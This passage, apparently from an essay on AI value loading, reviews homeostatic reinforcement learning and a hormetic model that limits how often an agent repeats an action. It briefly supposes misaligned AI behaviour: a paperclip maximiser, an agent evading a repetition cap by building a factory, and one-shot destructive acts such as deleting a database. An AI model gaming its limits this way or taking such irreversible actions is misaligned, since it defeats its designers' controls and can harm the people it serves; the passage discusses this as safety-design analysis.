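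The proof assumes that the animal estimates the effects of its actions correctly. In the theory, animals judge food by taste and smell before they digest it, which would explain why they seek saccharine although it contains no calories. Very palatable food may also add a bonus unrelated to need. With a bonus of 12 per meal, the third meal in the table would be worth 3 instead of −9, so the animal would eat it and end up above its set-point. A fourth meal would be worth −15 even with the bonus, so the animal would stop after three.

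A more basic objection is that there may be no stored set-point. On the "settling point" view, body weight stays stable because opposing influences happen to balance, and it shifts when the surroundings change. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a balance can be described mathematically as if it were a set-point. That reply is fair for a theory of behaviour but less helpful to a designer, who has to know what would move the balance.

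The theory also leaves the choice of set-points to evolution. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies this kind of reward to artificial agents with neural networks, but an artificial agent has no evolutionary history to provide its set-points. If its designers choose the wrong ones, the agent will still maintain them competently.

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how often an agent repeats an action. In *hormesis*, a small dose helps and a large one harms. The model treats each action as a dose with two effects on people, a short benefit and a weaker but longer-lasting harm. If the agent repeats the action too quickly, the harms build up faster than they fade.

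One example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. In a small office that needs roughly one paperclip an hour, the modelled benefit of making paperclips peaks at 0.9 an hour and falls to zero at 1.5. When the office needs a single batch of five, the benefit peaks at five and falls to zero at about 12. People would set these benefit curves for a few "seed" behaviours. The agent would estimate curves for behaviours similar to the seeds and ask a person about any that were not.

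Henry and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that the curve would peak at the number of paperclips they already knew the office needed. A plain cap would have worked as well in this example. The curves could be more useful for actions whose harm fades with time, because the agent can start again once the harm has faded. But some parameter values produce curves that never fall below zero, and these would allow unlimited repetition unless designers excluded them.

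Henry and colleagues also acknowledge that pleasure is an imperfect stand-in for human values, and that someone who inverted the reward model could cause catastrophic harm. It is also difficult to decide what counts as one action. An agent limited to 12 paperclips might build one paperclip factory, which would count as a single new behaviour. Limits on repetition also don't prevent an action that is disastrous the first time, such as deleting a database.

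The most practical suggestion is to start with limits well below the estimated safe level and raise them as people gain confidence in the model. The agent would do less useful work at first, but people could correct a badly chosen limit while it is still low enough that an agent reaching it would do little harm.
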